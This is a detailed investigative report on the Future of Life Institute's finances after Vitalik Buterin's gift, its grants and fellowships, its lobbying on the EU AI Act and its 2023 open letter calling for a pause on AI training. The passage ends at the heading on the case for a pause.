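Tallinn helps govern FLI, which campaigns for rules on advanced AI, and has a financial interest in Anthropic, one of the companies those rules would affect. Anthropic announced in May 2021, the month of Buterin's gift, that he had led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. FLI states on its website that donors do not influence its positions, with Tallinn as the one exception. It attributes the exception to his long service on the board and does not mention Anthropic.

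It is unclear which way Tallinn's investment in Anthropic would push him. The investment is a poor explanation for FLI's best-known demand, a halt to training the most powerful models, because a halt would have hurt Anthropic along with its competitors. But Anthropic could benefit from narrower rules, such as FLI's proposed limits on open-source models, which critics cited by InfluenceWatch say would protect large companies from start-ups. The simplest remedy would be for Tallinn to stay out of decisions on rules that affect Anthropic's competitors, but public accounts do not show whether he does.

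### How the gift became widely known

FLI never concealed that Buterin was a donor. It named its research fellowships after him and chose the first fellows in 2022. But it was slow to disclose how much he had given. US charities must publish the size of the contributions they receive but may withhold donors' names, so FLI's 2021 tax return gave the total without mentioning Buterin. The annual report that FLI released in October 2023 named him but still didn't say how much he gave.

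FLI disclosed the gift's value in its 2023 entry in the EU register, but the figure reached a wide audience only when Politico reported it in March 2024, nearly three years after the gift. FLI had spent much of that time lobbying over the EU's AI Act. Officials who met its staff in 2022 may well have thought they were dealing with a small academic charity.

FLI defends the arrangement as routine, and the defence has some merit. Universities and hospitals often keep their endowments in separate supporting foundations, and FLI gave the EU register a figure before any journalist had made it an issue. But most universities tell the public which foundation holds the endowment and how much is in it. To work this out for FLI, a reader needs the US tax returns of three charities and accounts from a German lobbying register, because Lightcone was not part of any consolidated accounts in 2022, according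 to its return. FLI did not publish its annual report for 2023 until June 2025.

The late disclosure also led people to overestimate FLI's wealth. The figure in Politico's headline was accurate, but the article's web address included the phrase "$665M crypto war chest". By the time the article appeared, FLI had lost about $274 million on asset sales and investments and had given away most of the rest. Its own net assets at the end of 2023 were $1.2 million, about half what it had before Buterin's gift.

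## What has the institute funded with its grants?

FLI announced a $25 million grants programme within two months of receiving Buterin's tokens. *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) carried the announcement, in which FLI thanked Buterin and "the Shiba Inu community" for the money. The programme amounted to less than 4% of the value FLI put on the gift and matched the most that Buterin says he expected FLI to get.

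FLI planned to award Shiba Inu Grants for research, education and other projects, and Vitalik Buterin Fellowships to people early in their careers. It wanted to reduce existential risk directly, for instance by making AI safer, and indirectly, by preventing wars and pandemics, countering nationalism in the media, improving international cooperation and developing hopeful visions of the future. It has since funded crop models, a news project and a conservation charity, which all arguably fit such broad aims. FLI paid in dollars and did not accept unsolicited applications, so it told applicants to wait for a call for proposals.

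### The Buterin fellowships

FLI pays doctoral fellows' tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at US, British or Canadian universities, and $10,000 for research costs. Postdoctoral fellows receive $80,000 a year and the same research fund. In the first round, nearly 100 people applied, and a panel of 25 outside academics chose eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher, according to Jones (2022) in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*. Four of the eight students were at Berkeley. Their subjects included making AI systems robust to unfamiliar situations and aligning very powerful systems with human values.

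Later classes were smaller. FLI announced four fellows in 2023 and another four, two of them postdoctoral, in 2024. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page lists 17 doctoral fellows in total, including two for 2025 and three for 2026. Five years of full stipends for 17 students would cost $3.4 million before tuition, a small sum relative to the gift. FLI is reconsidering the programme's direction. It took no applications in autumn 2026 and has given no date for restarting.

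Fellows must now agree to donate half of their gross pay, including stock options, if they take a job within two years at a company that is racing to build AGI and not pushing for strong binding regulation. The money goes to a charity that they and FLI agree on. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples of such companies, and the condition covers jobs on safety teams. FLI reasons that taking such a job does net harm to humanity.

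The condition makes sense if FLI is right about the companies, since without it FLI would be paying to train their staff. But many of the best-equipped safety teams work at these companies, and the condition could put off strong applicants who want to be able to join them. FLI's own directors have not kept their distance from AI companies, as Krakovna became a research scientist at DeepMind and Tallinn invested in Anthropic.

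### How much went to outside organisations?

FLI's headline grantmaking figures overstate how much outsiders received. Its annual report for 2023 gives a total of $9.9 million, but that includes about $0.7 million in contracts and awards and $6.5 million for the second transfer to the Lightcone Foundation. Another $2.1 million went to the Improve the News Foundation, the news project that Tegmark started. That leaves about $0.6 million for all other recipients.

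The table combines the grant totals in FLI's accounts with the recipients that Kindora lists, sorted into years using Grantable's totals. It leaves out contracts and awards.

| Year | All grants to charities | To related organisations | To Improve the News | To others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $9.2 million | $6.5 million | $2.1 million | $0.6 million |
| 2024 | $7.3 million | $0.2 million | None listed | $7.1 million |
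| 2025 | $26.7 million | Unknown | Unknown | At most $26.7 million |

The related organisation in 2024 was the conservation charity Wise Ancestors, which received $169,000. Nearly $1 million of that year's grants does not appear in the lists of US recipients. It probably went abroad or to individuals, and some could have gone to a related body in another country. FLI's accounts for 2025 do not list recipients, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase went to unrelated recipients.

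FLI also directed money that did not pass through its own accounts. Its annual report for 2023 describes 16 grants worth $8.6 million, most of them probably paid by the donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. With these included, FLI's traceable grants to outsiders total roughly $16.5 million from mid-2021 to the end of 2024, or about $25 million with Improve the News. These totals exclude the $180.9 million from 2022 that has no named recipient. So FLI may have taken three and a half years to give away the $25 million it announced, and a third of it went to a project its own president had started.

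### How FLI chose the recipients in 2023

FLI used outside advisers for many of the grants in its 2023 report. It joined Tallinn as a funder in a round run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant recommendations for wealthy donors. The fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) describes the method. Six recommenders each estimated how valuable another dollar would be to every applicant, given what that applicant had already received. Software then let the recommenders take turns allocating money to the applicant they most valued funding at that point. The recommenders discussed the results and revised their estimates, while the funders decided how far to defer to each recommender and made final adjustments.

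The method favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everybody mildly likes. This is a sensible way to fund research because the best ideas often divide people, but it makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a bad choice. FLI and Tallinn could still ignore the recommendations.

The fund's list and FLI's show the same amounts for the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory ($380,000) and Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant ($358,000), so FLI apparently paid both grants in full. FLI paid $1.4 million of the $3.2 million for a team at the Alignment Research Center that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Tallinn presumably paid the rest.

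### Technical research and nuclear war

Technical work on AI safety took a little over half of the $8.6 million. The largest grant, $1,858,000, went to FAR AI, which supports research that is too big for a university group and too unprofitable for a company. The second largest, $1,401,000, went to the Alignment Research Center's team. Redwood Research received $500,000 and Ought received $358,000. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley, received $481,000 through a partner charity, which received another $365,000 in 2024. That year FLI also joined a Survival and Flourishing Fund round on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are mechanisms built into AI chips to verify or limit how people use them.

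FLI's most traditional scientific programme offered at least $3 million in 2022 for research on how a nuclear war would affect people, the climate and the food supply. According to FLI's *Nuclear War Research* page, applicants first sent a short letter of intent, and FLI invited some to submit full proposals, which outside experts reviewed confidentially. The reviewers ranked projects by expected scientific impact per dollar, and FLI covered overheads up to 15% of a project's direct costs.

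The ten winning projects cover most of the steps from explosion to famine. One team is modelling how fires spread through a bombed city and how high the smoke rises. Others are studying how long the smoke would block sunlight, how much ozone the fumes from burning plastics would destroy, and how crops would respond to cold and waterlogged soil. Existing crop models were mostly built to study global warming, so they barely account for frost and their results may be too optimistic. Another team is building open software for designing war scenarios, including a version for the public.

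One of the teams had estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Those estimates came from one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model. Using several of each is a good way to test how much the results depend on the choice of model. FLI had just given its annual award to the discoverers of nuclear winter, so it was hardly neutral about the answer, but some of the new projects could easily produce lower death estimates as well as higher ones.

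The accounts do not give a total for the nuclear research programme. Kindora lists $619,861 for it in 2024 and another $292,264 in grants to three research institutions that were probably part of it. FLI also sent $2.47 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2024 for several projects. Published grants to three of those projects account for part of this sum, leaving at most $1.8 million for the nuclear research and one other project. The programme had therefore received no more than about $2.7 million by the end of 2024.

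### Policy, advocacy and the news

FLI has funded both think tanks and campaigners. In 2023 it recommended $769,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, $600,000 for an AI policy programme at Berkeley and $500,000 for the Center for Humane Technology, partly to help groups worried about existential risk agree on their messages. The Future Society, a nonprofit working on AI governance, has received about half a million dollars since 2021, including $120,000 for advocacy on the EU's AI Act.

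The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists a $1.5 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists for 18 months of work on AI's implications for nuclear deterrence, biology, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity. Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, received $250,000. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, received $294,160 for a project on long-term leadership. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, received $109,564 for research on the economics of advanced AI.

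The largest award in the 2024 report was $1.85 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to build a professional community around AI safety and influence policy. FLI's tax return for that year lists $1.5 million, so FLI may have paid the rest later. The association received general support again in 2025.

Some of these recipients are also FLI's political allies. Encode joined FLI's campaign against deepfakes, and The Elders published an open letter with FLI. Funders often work with groups that share their views, and the grants are not evidence that FLI bought anyone's opinion. But when FLI describes the deepfakes coalition as diverse and bipartisan, readers should know that at least one member gets some of its money from FLI.

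FLI's journalism grants have varied widely in size. In 2024, it gave $150,000 to Tarbell, which supports reporters covering AI, for original reporting on AI's harms. Between 2021 and 2023, it gave Improve the News $8.3 million, about 55 times as much, for "truth-finding tools" and to improve the information people get. That purpose fits the "pro-epistemics" work in the roadmap FLI had shown Buterin, so he could have foreseen some spending of this kind.

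Tegmark's part in Improve the News deserves more explanation than FLI has given. In its grant descriptions, FLI identifies Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation as related organisations, but not Improve the News. The 2023 annual report omits the $2.1 million grant, which would have been the largest listed. It is unclear what Tegmark's current position at the project is and whether he took part in FLI's decisions to fund it.

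The Future of Life Institute (FLI) seems to have shifted its priorities towards persuading the public. Its *2025 Grants* page describes eight institutional grants without giving amounts. They supported investigative journalism, film and online video, a faith-based project in Utah, a "pro-family" AI project, and work on positive visions of the future, as well as three organisations closer to research and policy. None of the eight was mainly for technical research. However, the page lists only a selection of grants, and FLI made many of its 2025 grants through calls for proposals. FLI's website also lists two smaller awards, $242,981 to the Institute for Security and Technology and $80,300 to Formation Research.

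### Organisations FLI helped to start

FLI and the Future of Life Foundation also try to create new organisations. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, describes the foundation as an incubator, and the foundation reportedly aims to launch three to five organisations a year.

Only two new organisations are easy to identify. Anna Yelizarova, who led special projects at FLI, developed the Windfall Trust there in 2024 before it became independent. It studies policy responses to AI and plans for different scenarios. FLI also helped to launch Wise Ancestors in 2022. Aguirre sits on both boards. Other start-ups may have received help without much publicity, but the known ones fall far short of the target. The low number may not be a failure, because good organisations are hard to found and a quota could lead the foundation to launch weak ones.

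### The Nya Dagbladet affair

In autumn 2022, FLI promised $100,000 to a foundation that the editors of Nya Dagbladet, a far-right Swedish online newspaper, were setting up, but it never paid the grant. Tegmark had signed a letter stating that FLI had approved the grant and intended to transfer the money promptly once the foundation was registered.

Expo, a Swedish magazine that investigates the far right, revealed the offer on 13 January 2023 in *Elon Musk-funded nonprofit run by MIT professor...* (2023), which drew on the foundation's filings with the Swedish authorities. The foundation first met on 1 August 2022, with the newspaper's senior editors as its board. Its stated purpose was to promote independent journalism, and it used FLI's promise to support its application for registration.

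FLI says it was at first positive about what it called a media project related to its goals, but had already changed its mind after further checks showed that the foundation did not share its values. It says it told the foundation in November that there would be no grant. When Expo first contacted FLI on 15 December, FLI replied the same day that it would not fund the project then or later. It insists that no outsider influenced the decision.

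FLI first responded publicly by complaining about Expo's headline and arguing that the Swedish government apparently did not consider the newspaper pro-Nazi, since it had given it $30,000 in 2021. A few days later, FLI explained that it had rejected the proposal partly because the newspaper endorsed "ethnopluralism", a far-right idea that ethnic groups should live separately to preserve their cultures. FLI also condemned antisemitism, white supremacy and racism. Critics reasonably asked why it had defended the newspaper's reputation if it had already found that the newspaper endorsed ethnopluralism.

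It made matters worse that Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had reportedly contributed to Nya Dagbladet. Shapiro declined to tell Expo whether he had been involved in contacts between the newspaper and FLI. There is no public proof that he was, and no evidence that either brother stood to gain from the grant. Still, a funder should examine a family link to an applicant before its president signs a letter.

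FLI's claim that it withdrew before Expo called is plausible, since it was able to give a firm answer on the day it was asked. FLI could settle the matter by publishing its November message to the foundation. Its description of the letter as a statement of intent, with more checks to come, is harder to accept, because the letter's only condition was registration and an applicant would naturally have expected the money. Tegmark, who is Swedish, could have looked at the newspaper's website himself before signing.

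Tegmark said afterwards that FLI was improving its vetting, but the details are not public. According to ProPublica, FLI's 2023 tax return lists a grants manager among its best-paid staff, while the 2022 return does not. She may have been hired for other reasons or already worked there. The panels that chose the fellows and the nuclear projects offered some protection against this sort of mistake, but FLI says its own leadership made the decisions about Nya Dagbladet.

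### Did the grants produce results?

Open Philanthropy reviewed FLI's first grants in 2017, but there seems to be no similar review of its later ones. FLI's annual reports since 2021 mostly describe what recipients hope to do. The fellowship page does list 15 papers as results, but they involve only five of the 17 doctoral fellows. Eleven come from the laboratory of one fellow, Zhijing Jin, now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Some of the 11 deal with political bias or content moderation, which FLI's own definition of existential safety research would exclude unless the work formed part of a plan to prevent much larger catastrophes.

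A better example is a 2023 paper on the flaws of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Three of the first eight fellows worked on it. The list is evidently incomplete, so the fellowships have probably produced more research than it includes. It is less clear how much of this research depended on FLI, because strong students at Berkeley or MIT can often find other funding. FLI accepted existing doctoral students only if they had no other money for this kind of work, but it did not set that condition for new ones.

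In 2024 FLI gave 16 recipients $15,000 each, or $240,000 in total, for papers on how AI might affect poverty, health, energy and climate, and on possible international institutions for governing AI. Most of the papers are publicly available on its website. They include designs for a global AGI agency and a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory, but no government has adopted any of the designs.

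The Alignment Research Center's testing team probably had more influence than any other recipient. It became a separate nonprofit, METR, later in 2023, and is now one of the best-known independent evaluators of AI models. FLI's $1.4 million came early, when the team had few other sources of money. But Tallinn was funding the team in the same round and could have afforded FLI's share as well, so METR might have developed in much the same way without Buterin's gift.

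## What did the institute seek and obtain in Brussels?

FLI's main goal in Brussels was to change the EU's AI Act, the first broad law on AI from a major regulator. It wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI, the EU's term for models, such as GPT-4, that people can use for many tasks. The final Act does cover them, but it does not require the independent checks before release that FLI had asked for. FLI deserves some credit for the coverage of these models, but many other groups wanted it too, and the release of ChatGPT probably mattered more than any of them.

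### A law about uses

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses in eight areas, including hiring and policing, and placed few or no requirements on most others.

This suits a program that screens job applications, but it is a poor fit for a language model, which has many other uses as well. Under the draft, a small company that built a hiring tool on OpenAI's GPT-3 would have had to show that the tool met the requirements, while OpenAI, which knew far more about the model, would have had almost no duties. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared regulating such systems under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

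Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, joined FLI in May 2021 to lead its European work, and Risto Uuk joined him as a policy researcher. Buterin made his gift the same month, so FLI had probably decided to expand into Europe before it knew about the money. In August, FLI published its first comments on the draft AI Act in *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021). According to a summary, *Literature note on Future of Life*, FLI asked the EU to account for future risks, protect fundamental rights better and encourage innovation.

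### What FLI proposed

The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published in March, contained drafts of four new articles on general-purpose AI. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) repeated them two months later. The articles defined a general-purpose system by its ability to do several jobs and made its original developer responsible for it. The developer would have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". It would also have to consider foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks, give customers safety information and register the system in an EU database. Before the system went on sale, an independent body would examine the developer's documents and quality controls.

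FLI argued that a flaw in one model could spread to hundreds of products. Researchers had found that GPT-3 associated Muslims with violence, and a bias like that could affect news articles, teaching materials and chatbots before anyone noticed. These models also surprised their own developers. For example, GPT-3 turned out to be able to write simple programs. Software can move into a new field much faster than the EU can pass another law.

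FLI also argued that the developers were nearly all large American or Chinese companies, while many of their customers were small European companies that couldn't inspect a model or afford to test it properly. It took much of this argument from ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI. The argument is strong because the company that trains a model can usually fix a flaw more cheaply than hundreds of customers can. But nobody can test a model for every possible use, and FLI's phrase "to the fullest extent possible" left regulators to decide how much testing was enough.

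### From the Council to the final deal

An EU law needs the agreement of the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, added the first article on general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act. The article mostly excluded such systems unless someone gave them a purpose that the Act covered. FLI was therefore trying to rewrite an existing article when it published its proposals.

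The Council agreed its version in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. It applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later, as Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks corporate lobbying, explains in *Byte by byte* (2023). The Council also let developers assess themselves and exempted those who ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse.

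Parliament went further in June 2023 by creating duties for foundation models, which others can adapt for many tasks. These included duties to reduce foreseeable risks and document how the model works. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) supported most of this but wanted the duties to cover all general-purpose AI. By their reading, Parliament's definition would have excluded Anthropic's model Claude because the company then sold it only as a finished product. Tallinn had invested in Anthropic, so on this point at least, FLI was lobbying against his financial interest.

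Brakel and Uuk also asked for three things that neither institution had fully accepted: independent assessment before release; an end to the Council's exemption, which they called an "unacceptable loophole"; and "know-your-customer" checks like those that banks make. A developer would ask its business customers how they planned to use or modify a model, check on them afterwards, and restrict access if it found a risk. Microsoft and OpenAI had already backed versions of these checks.

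In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They preferred codes of conduct that companies would write themselves, at first without penalties. France wanted to protect Mistral, a start-up that former French digital minister Cédric O was advising, and Germany had a start-up called Aleph Alpha. American companies were privately lobbying for much the same outcome, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. The two start-ups may well have been more persuasive, because governments could present protecting them as a matter of national interest.

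The negotiators reached a compromise in December. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a level that very few models had reached at the time.

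| FLI's request | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI by default | A separate chapter on general-purpose models | Obtained |
| Information for companies that build on a model | A duty for all developers, except those of most open-source models | Mostly obtained |
| Checks for misuse and new risks | A duty only for models with systemic risk | Partly obtained |
| No exemption for developers that rule out high-risk uses | No such exemption from the duties on models | Obtained |
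| Independent assessment before release | No such duty; developers may run their own tests | Not obtained |
| Know-your-customer checks | No such duty | Not obtained |
| An independent EU agency for AI | An AI Office inside the Commission | Partly obtained |

FLI got the coverage it wanted but not the strongest checks. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, an academic analysis, still describes the result as a significant shift towards governing AI before harm occurs, but questions whether the EU can enforce it.

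FLI also had mixed results on the rest of the Act. The Commission's draft banned harmful manipulation only when it was "subliminal". FLI wanted to remove that limit and to count harm to society as well as to individuals. The final ban also covers deceptive techniques and harm to groups, but not harm to society at large. The Act protects whistleblowers who report violations, as FLI had asked. FLI and the European consumer organisation BEUC had also warned that AI might become dangerous in unlisted fields, but the Commission still cannot add a ninth high-risk area without new legislation.

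### Staff, consultants and money

FLI's EU team had two people in January 2022, when Brakel and Uuk answered questions on a forum for effective altruists (*AMA*). They had contacted officials in at least five countries, including France, which then chaired the Council, and Sweden, which would chair it a year later. By November the team had three members. FLI's more recent entry in the EU Transparency Register lists six lobbyists, equal to 3.25 full-time posts.

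The entry, as quoted by Longterm Wiki, lists FLI's spending on EU advocacy in 2024 as €446,619, including salaries and a consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors. That is about $480,000, slightly more than FLI's total spending in 2020. FLI could perhaps have maintained a small Brussels team without Buterin's gift, but probably not while also paying for the rest of its work.

Changes in FLI's yearly spending are hard to trace because non-commercial organisations have not had to declare a lobbying budget in the register since September 2021. The consultancy's own entry shows that FLI paid it between €100,000 and €199,999 in 2023 for work on the AI Act, according to LobbyFacts' *DGA Group Europe SA* (2025). The firm, which had changed its name by then, employed 73 lobbyists and also worked for Reddit, Coca-Cola and a maker of heart drugs.

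The firm met senior Commission staff about AI in July 2023 and about the AI Act on 13 November, during the dispute over foundation models. LobbyFacts does not record which client the meetings were for. FLI is a good guess, because only two other clients on the firm's 2023 list, Pinterest and the professional association ISACA, had hired it to work on the AI Act.

FLI also gave grants to an ally, The Future Society, partly for advocacy on the AI Act. That group had four lobbyists in Brussels, equal to two full-time posts, and had held seven high-level meetings with the Commission, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024). FLI's declared spending therefore understates how much of its money went to advocacy on the Act.

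Technology companies spend €151 million a year on EU lobbying, 33.6% more than in 2023, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. The estimate is based on the companies' latest register entries, most of which should cover 2024, and is nearly 340 times what FLI declared for 2024. It includes lobbying on privacy, competition and other issues, whereas FLI worked almost entirely on AI. But even if only a tenth of the total concerned AI, the industry would have outspent FLI by more than thirty to one.

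*Big tech, banking, energy* (Soler, 2025) lists Meta and Microsoft among the individual companies that spent the most in the year to February 2025. The ranking included only organisations that spent more than €1 million, so each company spent at least twice as much as FLI. Business interests also had at least 565 meetings with members of Parliament about the AI Act, according to Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*.

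### How much credit does FLI deserve?

Bordelon wrote that FLI's lobbyists "helped ensure" that the Act included rules on foundation models. An earlier Politico article, which NEWS.am summarised, described FLI as having influenced some of the Act's most controversial parts in the previous year, with Google and Microsoft on the losing side. It quoted Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act. Zenner called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and said they had legal and technical expertise, though he thought they sometimes worried too much about technology.

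Zenner was well placed to judge. Voss had proposed a version of FLI's definition of general-purpose AI in his first draft opinion on the Act, as FLI noted in its own papers, though that does not establish who influenced whom. The final definition resembles the one Brakel and Uuk suggested in July 2023. Both refer to a wide range of "distinct" tasks and apply however a developer releases the system. But Brakel and Uuk said they had combined the Council's and Parliament's texts, so the negotiators could have reached similar wording on their own.

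The earlier Politico article came out in November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, so FLI had a reputation for influence before general-purpose AI became famous. In January 2022, Uuk had said that the biggest bottleneck in European AI policy was how few people worked on the issues that interested FLI. Two well-prepared people can have a lot of influence in a field that small, especially if they bring draft articles.

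Other organisations soon joined in. In October 2022 FLI published an open letter from ten civil society groups, including the digital rights organisations EDRi and Access Now, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). The letter called on the EU to make developers share responsibility with the companies using their systems. In April 2023 researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Mozilla Foundation argued in a brief that the Act must not exempt general-purpose AI, and more than 50 organisations and individuals signed it. Several of these people were impatient with talk of superintelligence. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, wanted general-purpose AI regulated without anyone "being distracted by hype", according to the Mozilla Foundation.

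ChatGPT changed the politics of general-purpose AI because many officials were now using such a system themselves. FLI's pause letter of March 2023 also helped keep the subject in the news. European legislators "quickly realized" that such models needed rules of their own, according to Politico (2025), so Parliament would very probably have written some rules without FLI. FLI's most plausible contribution came earlier, when it helped get the question into the negotiations before most politicians cared about it. If no article on general-purpose AI had been under discussion in late 2022, Parliament would have had to start from nothing with only a year left before the final deal.

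### Did FLI distract from present harms?

Critics worried that FLI would draw attention to unlikely catastrophes and away from existing problems such as discrimination and surveillance. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Bordelon she was concerned about FLI's influence on regulators who did not understand the technology well. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, argues more generally in its *Position Paper* that superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models already need urgent regulation. The group takes long-term risks seriously but rejects an exclusive focus on them.

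FLI's staff replied that the two kinds of work can go together. Brakel and Uuk pointed out that FLI had backed an EDRi statement on bias and discrimination, and that a flawed general-purpose model could spread discrimination more widely. Brakel told Politico that AI safety failures were already happening, citing plane crashes in which the pilots could not override an autopilot.

The charge is weaker in Brussels than it might be elsewhere. FLI's May 2022 paper on general-purpose AI does not mention extinction, and most of it deals with bias, product safety and small businesses. FLI's proposals also did not require weakening the rules on hiring or policing. The critics have better grounds to complain about candour. On the effective altruists' forum, Brakel and Uuk listed reducing "(existential) risk" as a top priority, but FLI put this much less plainly in its papers for officials. Lobbyists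 do this all the time, and the arguments about bias were sound whatever FLI's motives, but an official who had read only the papers would not have known what worried FLI most.

Mitchell also thought that strict rules on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, could protect the biggest companies from competition. FLI had wanted its definition to cover these models explicitly. The final Act exempts them from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk.

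### After the Act became law

The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect a year later, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

FLI turned to helping people use the law and influencing its details. It runs a website about the Act with a searchable copy of the text and a tool that helps companies work out which duties apply to them. FLI discloses its ownership on a separate page of the site, though the address, artificialintelligenceact.eu, could easily be mistaken for an official one. FLI says that in November 2024 it also sent the Commission comments on the scientific panel that advises on general-purpose models.

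The more important dispute was over the code of practice, a voluntary document that describes how developers can meet their duties. FLI asked in its Bundestag lobby register entry (2025) for the code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties. Large companies and the US government pushed for a less demanding code. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. In late April 2025 the US government wrote to the Commission to complain of "flaws" in the draft, and the Commission then missed its legal deadline of 2 May.

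Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Big Tech had weakened the code considerably, but the final version, published in July 2025, was still closer to FLI's position on testing than the Act was. It calls for outside evaluators to test models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or unless the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. FLI thus got a good part of its oldest request, but only from companies that chose to sign. The testing rule also creates work for evaluators such as METR, whose team FLI had funded early on.

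By then the EU was becoming less willing to regulate AI. It had already dropped a planned directive, on which FLI had commented, to help consumers claim compensation for harm caused by AI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk requirements, most of which were due in August 2026, to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Politico's *The EU promised to lead on regulating artificial intelligence* (2025) attributed the shift to pressure from the United States and technology companies. The proposal did not change the dates for the rules on general-purpose models, the part of the Act that FLI had worked on most.

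By June 2026, Big Tech was spending €73 million a year on EU lobbying, more than the finance sector, and had stepped up its opposition to enforcing Europe's digital rules, according to *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026). The figure covers only companies and associations that each spent at least €1 million.

It is unclear how hard FLI fought the delay. In the German lobbying register, it had listed the AI Act among its projects in 2024 and the code of practice in 2025. By June 2026 its only specific project in the register was a treaty on autonomous weapons, and it reported spending nothing on lobbying in Germany in 2025. The register covers only the German parliament and government, so FLI may well have kept working on the Act in Brussels.

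## What did the 2023 pause letter ask for, and what followed?

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. More than 30,000 people signed, and no laboratory stopped. In 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories began calling for slower progress, but they wanted something different from FLI's pause, and the letter probably had little to do with their change of mind.

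### The request

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for the pause to begin immediately, to be public and verifiable, and to include all the important developers. If the pause could not be arranged quickly, the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium. Under the proposal, companies could keep selling their existing models, and most AI research could continue.

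FLI based the letter's timing on OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. FLI agreed and wrote that "that point is now."

During the pause, which would last at least six months, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for designing advanced AI, and outsiders would audit compliance. The rules were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody knew how to show this for a system like GPT-4, and nobody does now, so a government that took the standard literally would have had to extend the pause indefinitely.

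FLI also wanted developers to help governments set up new regulators, track very capable systems and large stocks of computing power, and make companies liable for harm. It called for watermarks on synthetic media, a system of audits and certificates, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI would cause.

The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised this problem in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute answered in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the computation used in training was a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. This was workable in principle, and the EU later adopted the same kind of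 measure in its AI Act. But OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so in March 2023 outsiders could not have known where the threshold was.

### Drafting and signatures

FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Russell, the heads of several AI nonprofits and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The other signatories first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign it.

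FLI dated the letter 22 March, but someone shared it on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters began adding names. The false signatories included Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. FLI then started checking new signatures.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. FLI had collected 27,565 signatures by 5 May and more than 30,000 by September. Most signatures were therefore added after the checks began, and the early fakes probably made little difference to the total, though they were easy for the press to write about.

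All five of FLI's founders signed, as did Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the physicist John Hopfield and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Hopfield and Acemoglu won Nobel Prizes the following year. Krakovna was one of three DeepMind researchers near the top of the list. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who could have stopped the training, did not sign.

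### The case for a pause

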